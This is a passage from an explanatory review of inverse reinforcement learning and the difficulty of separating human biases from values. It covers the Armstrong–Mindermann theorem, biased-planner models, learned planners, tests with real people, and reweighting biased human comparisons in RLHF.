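Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest if the measure also counts running time, and that the other two do as well if planners can read the code of a reward function. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but would still allow mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in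 the rest. Introducing *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal account of the result, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Engineers use other methods to discourage needless complexity in neural networks, and Shah considers the result only suggestive about those methods.

### Why more situations do not settle it

IRL researchers knew about ambiguity long before this result. Some of it is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. Some of it comes from watching people in too few situations. If someone walks to work along the river every day, they may enjoy the river or just be taking the shortest route. An observer could find out by watching them in a town where the river path is the long way round. In their overview of the subject, Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues (2021) with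 showing that combining information from several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity.

The method works because the observer assumes they know how the walker turns preferences into routes, so observing the walker in a new town tests only the preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the planner is also unknown, and the policy already specifies the walker's route in every town, so a new town adds no information. For the same reason, offering the cautious bettor other stakes and odds would not settle whether their loss aversion belongs in the planner p or the reward R.

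Even if we know the planner, we may not be able to separate bias from value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people whose preferences change as time passes. An exponential discounter multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each step of delay, while a hyperbolic discounter divides it by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k is a constant. Only exponential discounting never leads people to reverse their plans merely because time has passed.

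Their example is a gym. Buying a membership costs 1 unit of reward, exercising costs 16, and the benefits, which arrive one step after the exercise, are worth 30. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile from home:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person has bought the membership, the exercise is no longer in the future, and finishing the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with this change in preference. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home and never buys the membership.

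Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour can leave the reward function too uncertain to identify the best policy under exponential discounting, even when the observer knows which type the person is, exactly how they discount, and how often they make Boltzmann random errors. In almost any environment where every sequence of actions eventually ends, each reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor matches the person's own discounting over the first step.

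In the gym example, suppose another naive person gets 1 unit of pleasure from buying a membership, is indifferent to the exercise, and then loses 2 units from being sore. From home, their best plan is to buy the membership and leave, which is worth 1. At the gym, exercising is worth 0 − 2/2 = −1. These values are the same as the first person's, so the two people will behave identically, down to the frequency of their random errors. Both will usually buy a membership and not use it. But without any discounting, the first person would gain 13 in total by buying the membership and exercising, and should be encouraged to do so. The second would lose 1 in total by doing the same, but gain 1 by buying the membership and going home.

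An observer could tell these two apart in a different environment, for example by offering them the after-effects of exercise without the exercise. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns one environment at a time. But no experiment would answer why exponential discounting should define what is best for someone who doesn't discount that way. The person prefers to exercise when at home and prefers not to when at the gym, so, as Skalse and Abate point out, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

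### Ruling out the absurd accounts

A natural response to the theorem is that a few obvious assumptions would rule out the degenerate pairs. One commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a kitchen knife that morning and making a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. They argued that any account on which they wanted to be stabbed is wrong, and that a fairly small number of such examples would eliminate most of the dangerous reward functions.

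Armstrong agreed that excluding any particular reward function is easy, but he expected many others simpler than the right one to remain. He thought that anyone who supplied enough examples to exclude them all would have specified the right one by hand. Neither of them had a way to measure how many examples that would take.

The kitchen example rules out the person who wants nothing and the person who wants to lose money by assuming that people don't want to stab themselves. Almost everyone accepts this assumption, but it doesn't follow from the behaviour. The example doesn't help settle what people actually disagree about, which is whether someone who declines the bet is making a mistake or really minds losing. Both kinds of people make sandwiches, and both usually choose sensibly by their own standards.

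Another commenter suggested looking for self-defeating choices. If a person trades a pear and a coin for an apple, the apple for a plum, and the plum for the original pear, they end up with the same pear and one coin fewer. But the commenter noted that this counts as a bias only if trading has no value in itself. For someone who enjoys haggling, the trades may have been worth the coin.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

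Laidlaw and Russell (2021) are more optimistic. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, they show that some imperfect decision-makers reveal their exact preferences if they have to decide under uncertainty.

The main example is a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treating is better when q is above c. An observer who knows the probabilities can therefore infer the doctor's values from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

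Only borderline cases help us estimate c, because every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends a healthy one home, whatever the doctor's value of c. If patients' probabilities of a heart attack are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The method also works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best use of those two measurements. An observer who knows this can work out the probability of a heart attack given those measurements alone, and find c almost as before. An observer who doesn't know which tests the doctor ignores can infer this from the doctor's decisions, if a further technical condition holds. Halving the error then takes about four times as many decisions.

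This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which Laidlaw and Russell cite, that a suboptimal person's preferences cannot in general be learned. The theorem does not apply here because Laidlaw and Russell restrict the planner. They assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes a doctor who wants patients to die. They also assume that the doctor picks the best rule among those under consideration. If they assume only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal, c is no longer identifiable, even with unlimited data.

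The method can measure how heavily the person who declined the bet weighs losses against gains, but it assumes that this weighting is a preference rather than a bias. Suppose the assistant could watch the person respond to the same stakes at many odds, and saw them start accepting when the chance of winning $110 reached 64.5%. Someone who only counted dollars would start at 47.6%. The assistant could conclude that the person gives losses twice the weight of gains, since 200/(200 + 110) = 0.645. But the model assumes that people minimize their expected cost, so it treats all of this extra weight as a preference. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not decide this way, and leave prospect theory, the best-known theory of loss aversion, to later work.

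A doctor who is slower to treat uninsured patients raises the same difficulty. Laidlaw and Russell propose testing for discrimination by estimating a separate c for each group. A higher c for uninsured patients would mean that the doctor is more willing to let their heart attacks go untreated. But the doctor might care equally about everyone and wrongly believe that uninsured patients have fewer heart attacks. Laidlaw and Russell's model of a doctor who gives some evidence the wrong weight could describe that mistake. The researcher's choice of model then determines whether the same decisions count as prejudice in the doctor's values or an error in their beliefs.

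### Looking inside the decision

The theorem is about behaviour, so an observer who could also see how a person reaches a decision would have more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player named Alice. She holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house of kings and tens. Her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and she calls.

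Alice may want money and call because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, so she calls in order to lose, having concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. She calls in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

An observer who could read Alice's thought process as lines of a program would know what she wanted, provided that the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%.

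*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* examines that condition. Suppose one part of Alice's program outputs a number that depends only on how confident Bob looks. The number might be an estimate of how good his cards are. But if Alice considers Bob a habitual bluffer, his confidence suggests that his cards are bad, and the same number means the opposite. The post proposes looking at how the number changes with experience. If Bob looks confident and then shows a strong hand, and the program then expects stronger hands when he looks confident, this part is probably estimating his cards.

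The test can fail if Alice learns badly. In a word game, Bob gives the clue "aquatic" to make her choose "dolphin", and she chooses "New York". Her model of how Bob associates words might get worse with every round. She could be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or trying to lose with a good one. The post suggests looking at the rest of her mind. If the faulty part belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, we can reasonably say she is trying to understand him and failing.

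This reveals more than watching Alice play, since it can distinguish goals that lead to the same action. Ordinarily, we could also find out her goal by watching her play other hands, such as one in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but say that we would already be making many assumptions about how people work when we interpreted those hands.

Inspection is less useful for the declined bet. Suppose a brain scan showed beyond doubt that the person's brain doubles the weight of every possible loss before they choose. We would know that loss aversion caused the refusal, but we would still have to decide whether the doubling is part of what the person cares about or interferes with it, and a more detailed scan would not settle that question.

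### What people assume about one another

People still judge each other's motives and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. These assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

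*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) sketches an optimistic and a pessimistic answer to how many assumptions a machine needs to separate biases from values. On the optimistic view, a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, and a general statement that people are at least weakly rational would be enough to start with. They would let the machine make sense of psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which contain an enormous amount of information about what people want and where they go wrong.

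Without those first examples, the books would be of little use, because writing is behaviour too. A machine could predict every word of a psychology paper and still treat the paper as just another thing a human did. People don't take a dishonest politician's speech as a literal account of his or her aims, and the machine would have no more reason to take the psychology paper literally.

On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate them. Armstrong notes that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste for something, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. Moral ideas about purity seem to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. A machine might therefore learn the labelled cases and misclassify everything else, and more intelligence would not help if the categories had no clear boundaries.

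Armstrong wrote this before chatbots were widely used. Chatbots can now readily explain that anchoring is a bias and that disliking disgusting chocolate is not, as the optimistic view would predict, but the people who wrote their training text agree on these cases. People disagree about whether refusing a favourable bet is a bias, and a machine that has learned to judge as people do has learned that disagreement too.

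Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone declines the bet but is glad when a friend accepts a similar one, the difference could expose a bias that affects actions more than approval. This might reduce the number of labels a machine needs, although Martin expects it to need some. But the machine still needs a reason to treat the approval as a better guide than the refusal, since the person may have approved because it was the friend's money.

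Treating approval as the better guide is a normative assumption, and so is treating regret as the sign of a mistake. For the declined bet, one designer might assume that small bets should be judged by their average payoff, so the assistant should accept. Another might assume that people who understand an offer and keep refusing it do not want it, so the assistant should decline. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that designers need some such assumption, but it gives them no reason to choose one over the other.

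## Modelling specific biases and learning from them

A designer who assumes that a particular bias is a mistake can build it into the planner, then infer reward from behaviour. Evans and colleagues did this for people who have false beliefs and people who give in to temptation, such as a smoker who regrets each cigarette. Later studies found that behaviour shaped by some known biases reveals more about what a person wants than rational behaviour does.

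### Working backwards from a biased planner

The designer first writes a program that plans as a person with the bias would. A computer then runs this program on many candidate reward functions, to find out how someone with each of them would behave. It compares the predictions with what the person actually did and raises the probability of the candidates that predicted it well. If the designer doesn't know how strong the bias is, the computer tries every combination of reward function and bias, and applies Bayes' rule to the pairs (∝ means "is proportional to"):

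P(reward, bias | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward, bias) × P(reward, bias)

The last factor expresses the designer's assumptions. Evans and colleagues assign probability only to a small family of planners, none of which tries to lose. This rules out the absurd accounts that the impossibility theorem allows.

Their main example is a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but stops at the second donut branch on the way and eats there instead. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both discount hyperbolically, but Alice is naive about this and Beth is sophisticated, so only Beth foresees that she would stop for a donut if she passed the shop.

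To illustrate the inference with numbers, suppose a donut is worth 4, the café is worth 10, and the value of a reward d steps away is divided by 1 + d. The first branch is 3 steps away. The second is 4 steps away, on the direct route to the café, which is 6 steps away. When Alice sets out, the café is worth 10/7 = 1.43 to her and the nearest donut 4/4 = 1, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second branch, the donut is worth 4 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. Beth foresees this and takes a detour of 8 steps, because the café is then worth 10/9 = 1.11 to her when she sets out, still more than the nearest donut.

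Now suppose the observer doesn't know what the café is worth to Alice. She would have gone straight to the nearest donut if it were worth less than 7, and walked past the second branch if it were worth more than 12. Her walk therefore shows that the café is worth between 7 and 12 to her, so she prefers it to the donut she ate. An observer who allows only for random error has to treat the walk as a blunder, because someone who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer branch and someone who wanted the café would not have stopped.

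In the actual model, the observer is also unsure about the value of the donut, the strength of the discounting, the amount of random error, and whether the walker is naive, sophisticated or not a hyperbolic discounter. The walker may also be wrong about the town, so the planner represents the walker's beliefs as probabilities and updates them when the walker sees something new. If Beth's longer route passes a closed noodle shop, for example, she may have gone there expecting it to be open and then settled for the café. The observer then has two good explanations of the same walk and divides the probability between them.

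The model can also infer a preference for the option chosen less often. In one test, a walker eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by Beth's detour. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The biased-planner model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, since someone who wanted donuts would have no reason to avoid the shop.

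### Comparing the model with human observers

Alice and Beth are invented, so nobody can check what they really wanted. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model's conclusions with those of 120 people who saw the same walks. The researchers told the participants that the walker knew the town and showed them earlier trips to the café. The participants thought the most plausible explanations were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it, ahead of a wish for variety, a liking for long walks or a simple preference for donuts.

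Another 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. The three types of explanation they gave most often were also the three that the model scored highest. Both the people and the model favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. The model did so because temptation explains the walks only if the values fall within a narrow range, like 7 to 12 above.

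The results for the three meals are weaker. Of 50 people, 54% inferred a preference for the café, close to the model's 0.59. But the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the true figure could be an even split. People evidently did more than count meals, but it is not clear that they discounted the donuts as evidence of preference.

Agreement with human observers shows that the model interprets behaviour much as people do. But people may share a mistaken theory of temptation, in which case the model has reproduced their mistake. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other ways to test such algorithms.

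### When a bias reveals more than rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked whether a biased person is harder to learn from than a rational one if the observer knows exactly what the bias is. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation s for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ V(s′)]

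For each action, the person considers every situation s′ that might follow, adds the immediate reward r to the value of s′, and weights the sum by the probability P of reaching s′. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. The value of s is the total for the best action.

Chan and colleagues produce eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing parts of this equation. To model an illusion of control, they raise each probability to a power n and rescale the results to add up to 1. If n is 2, a person whose action works 80% of the time plans as though it worked 94% of the time (0.64/(0.64 + 0.04)). To model short-sightedness, they lower γ. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value, but at 0.5 it keeps 0.1%.

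They tested these planners in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three situations had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched a simulated person for up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each candidate. For seven of the eight types, including the Boltzmann planner, the observer learned more with at least one setting than it did from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a loss-averse planner based on prospect theory. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The experiment therefore shows only that a bias can help an observer who knows about it.

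This is because an observer learns only from differences in behaviour, and rational people with different goals often behave alike. In one small grid, a large reward lies beyond a hole, and a smaller reward nearby is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person makes the detour to the large reward in both cases. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearby reward only if it is worth 1, so an observer can infer its value from what they do.

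Chan and colleagues found the same effect when a simulated driver had to merge into traffic. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in the weight they gave to speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer gained only 0.004 nats of information about the reward function. Identifying it with certainty would take ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the gain was 0.696 nats, about as much as a truthful answer to one yes-or-no question. The short-sighted driver left the road to overtake the car in front if the weight on speed was high enough, and merged normally if it was lower.

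Here a bias is evidence about a person's values but not part of them. The driver gains nothing by leaving the road, but doing so shows how much they want to go fast. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

### When inference is worse than none

The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When the simulated people had other biases and the observer assumed Boltzmann choice, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial probabilities.

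For example, an observer believes a distant reward is equally likely to be worth 4 or nothing, then sees a person walk to a nearby reward worth 1. If the person cannot plan far enough ahead to consider the distant reward, they would do this in either case, so an observer who knows about this limitation keeps both probabilities at 50%. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, people choose 1 over 4 only 5% of the time but choose 1 over nothing 73% of the time. An observer who assumes this model lowers the probability that the distant reward is worth 4 to 6% after one such walk, and to less than 0.03% after three. If the distant reward is worth 4, this observer becomes more confident with each walk that it is worth nothing.

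An approximate model of the bias often avoids this. In many of the experiments, an observer who knew the type of bias but was wrong about its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. So did an observer who knew the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula, such as a low discount factor for someone who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

The claim that inference can be worse than no inference depends partly on how Chan and colleagues score the observer. Their score is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer assigns to the true reward function, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An observer with a poor score might still know enough about the person's goals to be useful.

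### A distorted reward or a different reward

Chan and colleagues model loss aversion by passing every reward through a function f before the person plans. A gain of r counts as ln(1 + r) and a loss of r counts as −c × ln(1 + r), where c sets the strength of the loss aversion. The equation becomes:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [f(r) + γ V(s′)]

This is also the equation for a perfectly rational person whose reward function is f(r), so the loss-averse person and that rational person act identically in every environment. This may explain why loss aversion was the exception in the random environments.

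For the coin toss that pays $110 or loses $100, the value of accepting under this formula is 0.5 × ln 111 − 0.5 × c × ln 101, which is negative if c is above 1.02. As with the weight λ, an observer cannot tell from the refusal whether f belongs in the planner or in the reward function. In the experiments, the observer recovered r because the researchers had programmed it to treat f as a bias. It could then convert f(r) back into r, since f never gives two different rewards the same value.

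The modeller therefore decides whether to call f a bias. Chan and colleagues define a person as irrational if their planner sometimes earns less than the maximum expected reward. By this definition, the loss-averse person is irrational if reward means r, but rational if it means f(r). The same applies to one of their models of short-sightedness, in which a person with a γ of 0.9 counts as biased because the environment's γ is 0.99. Someone who planned perfectly but cared less about the future would act the same way.

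An illusion of control is easier to recognize as an error because it involves a false belief. The person expects an action to work 94% of the time, and an observer who knows the real figure is 80% can tell that they are wrong.

An observer has a similar problem with beliefs. If a restaurant serves a good meal half the time and a diner remembers 40% of the bad meals as good, the diner remembers 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of all meals as good. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this diner makes exactly the same pattern of choices as an unbiased diner whose restaurant is good 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices, and doesn't know how often the meals are really good, can only guess which diner is which.

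Biechy and colleagues also show that intervention can expose confirmation bias, in which people dismiss bad outcomes more readily the surer they are that an option is good. If a system makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will abandon it, whereas a person with a strong enough confirmation bias will keep choosing it. This test requires the system to give people bad outcomes on purpose. It is also valid only if those outcomes are all they care about. For example, a diner who keeps returning to a restaurant after many bad meals may like the waiter rather than be biased about the food.

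### Learning the planner from data

People have many biases at once, and psychologists have probably not discovered all of them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead of writing it by hand. They represented it as a neural network whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. Training could adjust the planner to fit known rewards, or the rewards to fit a known planner.

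Because of the impossibility theorem, they needed some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two ways of ruling out absurd planners. The first learns the planner from tasks whose rewards are already known, then uses it to infer the rewards in new tasks. The second assumes that people are close to rational. It first trains the planner to imitate perfect choices, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

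They tested both methods on simulated people in randomly generated grids of 14 by 14 squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type also had a version that made Boltzmann random errors. They measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred reward function.

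| Assumption about the person | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a rational starting point | 86.4% |
| Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Perfect choice | 67.0% |

Learning the planner helped, but the neural network introduced errors of its own. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed people choose almost perfectly. When people made no random errors, the exact planner earned more than the planner learned from known rewards, whichever bias people had. With overconfident people, for instance, it earned 97.5% and the learned planner earned 82.1%. But when overconfident people also made random errors, the exact planner earned only 8.7%, while the learned planner earned 79.2%.

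The two studies measured different things, so the 80% for Boltzmann choice does not necessarily contradict Chan and colleagues' finding that this assumption can be worse than no inference. In Shah and colleagues' grids, an assistant can do well by finding the best square and staying there, even if it is wrong about the value of every other square. Chan and colleagues scored only the probability assigned to the exact reward function.

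In one experiment, Shah and colleagues removed the rational starting point and trained the planner and rewards together from scratch. For a person who planned perfectly, this version predicted 72% of actions in grids with rearranged walls, compared with 64% for the version with the rational start. Yet pursuing the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the other version. Training had found a planner and a reward function that fitted the behaviour well together, but the reward function was useless on its own. Rohin Shah told Daniel Filan in an interview that he would expect a random reward function to score near zero in these grids. The impossibility theorem therefore describes something that can happen in practice, and an engineer who judged the two systems by their predictions would have chosen the wrong one.

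*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer the reward function directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples of behaviour paired with the correct reward function. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method came close to the maximum for every type of simulated person. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it avoids the errors that come from first learning a planner and then running it in reverse.

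They also tested the method on simulated robot arms, and it handled systematic errors better than heavy random ones. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its target, the network can learn to reverse the mistake. It even learned that the goal was to pick up an object and place it somewhere when the gestures only pointed towards the destination. A robot trained on these inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

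Both this method and Shah and colleagues' first one need examples in which someone already knows what the person wants. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be exactly twice as good as one. But this is true only for people who weigh probabilities correctly, and many do not. Whoever prepares the training examples would also still have to decide whether declining the bet is a mistake.

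### Tests with real people

Chan and colleagues and Shah and colleagues used only simulated people, because researchers can choose a simulated person's bias and know the true reward function, which they can't do with a real person. Schwarzer and colleagues also simulated their demonstrators. Simulated people are common in research on learning from comparisons and ratings too. According to a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods proposed from 2012 to 2024 on people other than themselves.

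A few early studies fitted biased planners to real behaviour. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, recorded ten people in a driving game. A model that allowed for attitudes to risk described their driving better than one that assumed they cared only about average outcomes, especially when they might crash. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assumed that people act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about what their actions do, and inferred those beliefs. They tested the method with 12 people and report that it modelled users' intentions more accurately. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) infers both a person's goal and how long they think before acting, and applies this to mazes, language and chess.

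In a larger study from November 2026, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues analysed how 52 people crossed a simulated road and 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their model assumes that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number changes with the situation. It learns one reward function for all planning depths, then estimates which depths best explain a person's choices in each situation. The researchers compared the model with a standard method that assumes people plan for the whole future, using road scenes that were not used to train either method.

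The new model predicted the pedestrians' next action correctly 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the standard method. For the drivers, it was correct 72% of the time, compared with 63%. Plain imitation, which infers no reward, did better than both, at 69% for pedestrians and 79% for drivers.

Allowing for limited foresight made much less difference to the inferred rewards. The two methods' rewards correlated at 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Repeated runs of a single method correlated at about 0.80 to 0.85 for the pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for the drivers, so for the drivers, changing the model of foresight altered the inferred reward about as much as running the same program again. The study provides good evidence that people's foresight is limited, but it doesn't show that modelling this limit helps an observer infer what people want. In Shah and colleagues'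 simulations, after all, the system that made better predictions inferred a worse reward function.

The estimates of foresight were not very stable. Kim and colleagues found that more anxious pedestrians varied their planning depth less, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after they controlled for people's scores. More impulsive drivers changed their planning depth more when another car was close, but estimates of that change were only weakly consistent across training runs on the highway data.

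Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, found a reason why the biases that matter most may be hard to infer from behaviour. Their method tries to infer what drivers overlook, such as whether a driver who crosses a patch of ice accepted the risk or didn't notice the ice. In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, although hitting a parked car was penalised ten times as heavily. Their model assumes that people pay attention to whatever matters for their plans. When an object matters a lot, this outweighs the habit of ignoring it, so the habit has little effect on behaviour and is hard to infer. They also applied the method to scenes from real roads, but again with simulated drivers.

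Economists have much more experience with real choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and machine-learning researchers independently developed closely related models and ran into the same ambiguity about rewards. The largest real-world use of IRL they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred people's route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Kim and colleagues note that a version of this system that planned only ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with no planning limit. Inferred rewards can therefore be useful on a large scale without a detailed model of human bias, at least for a task as familiar as choosing a route.

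Economists have also tried to measure present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, from decisions about mammograms and insecticide-treated mosquito nets. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that such estimates require an exclusion restriction, such as a fact that changes a person's future prospects but not how pleasant or unpleasant the choice is now. Any response to that fact shows how much weight people give to the future. Researchers must assume that the fact has no direct effect on present enjoyment, because the choices alone cannot establish this. The method also relies on people foreseeing their own present bias, and does not readily extend to naive people like Alice.

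A bias that seems to explain real behaviour very well may still fail a direct test. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports a field experiment in which few borrowers chose a structured repayment plan, although such plans also helped those who would not have chosen them. Naive present bias would explain this, since people who don't expect to be tempted see no need for structure. But present bias, as measured by a survey, did not predict who chose the plan. Present-biased borrowers did not benefit more from the plan either. If anything they benefited less, although the difference was not statistically significant. The survey measure has known weaknesses, so it may have missed a real bias. An algorithm that modelled the borrowers as planners with naive present bias, and had only their choices as data, would have had no such measure to check its explanation against.

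## Biased comparisons in the training of language models

People who compare chatbot answers have many biases at once, and nobody has written a planner that models them all. Researchers who train language models have tried simpler remedies. Some give less weight to judgements that look biased, some change how they collect judgements, and some build findings from psychology into the training objective.

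### Giving suspect judgements less weight

In a well-known experiment, people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They are then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If people with this intuition rate a chatbot's answers to the question, most of them will give the wrong answer a higher rating.

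*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a lower β for such choices. A second language model, acting as a judge, estimates the probability D that bias influenced the rater's choice, and the comparison then gets its own β:

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how steeply β falls around that point. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β falls from 0.95 to 0.05 when the judge's estimate D for a choice rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

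One fixed β cannot correct a biased majority, but a β that varies can. Suppose three raters choose the wrong answer and one chooses the right answer. Let d be the right answer's reward minus the wrong answer's. If every β is 1, the best-fitting d is ln(1/3), or about −1.1, so the wrong answer ranks higher. Now suppose the three wrong choices have a β of 0.1 and the right one has a β of 0.9. The training loss is then:

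−ln σ(0.9d) − 3 ln σ(−0.1d)

This is lowest when d is about +1.7, so the right answer ranks higher even though it lost the vote. It ranks higher whenever the βs of the raters who chose it add up to more than the βs of those who did not. Here the totals are 0.9 and 0.3. If nobody had chosen the right answer, its total would be zero, and lowering the other βs would not put it ahead.

The researchers tested this on CogBias, a collection of about 30,000 multiple-choice cases designed to reveal biases in language models. For each case, they paired the least biased answer with the most biased one. They simulated raters who chose the most biased answer three times as often as the other, trained a reward model on these choices, and used it to train a small language model. The finished model gave the least biased answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. With β fixed at 1, it did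 so only 1.8% of the time. Results were about as bad with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or set at random.

The judge has to assess the rater's choice and not just the question. In a smaller experiment, the researchers also tried basing β only on whether the question was likely to provoke bias. Accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β, whereas basing it on the choice alone gave 54.6%. A rater who avoids the Linda trap provides an especially useful label, and a method that distrusts every answer to the Linda question throws that label away. (This experiment had only 21 test questions.)

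The researchers also varied how many of the simulated labels were biased:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When there is one biased label for each correct one, the labels contain no information about which answer is better. The improvement from 47.9% to 82.7% must therefore come from the judge, which by itself identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. In this case the method effectively replaces the raters' opinions with the judge's.

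The results for individual biases fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers note that a bad judge did no further damage, but the model with a fixed β already chose the biased answer almost every time, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen.

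Simulated raters and designated least-biased answers make this problem easier than the real one. The researchers also used examples with known answers to choose θ and k, and to find the biases for which the judge's estimates pointed the wrong way. The experiment shows that a competent judge can steer a reward model towards a standard that someone has already specified. Few people would dispute the standard for the Linda question, because the popular answer contradicts the laws of probability.

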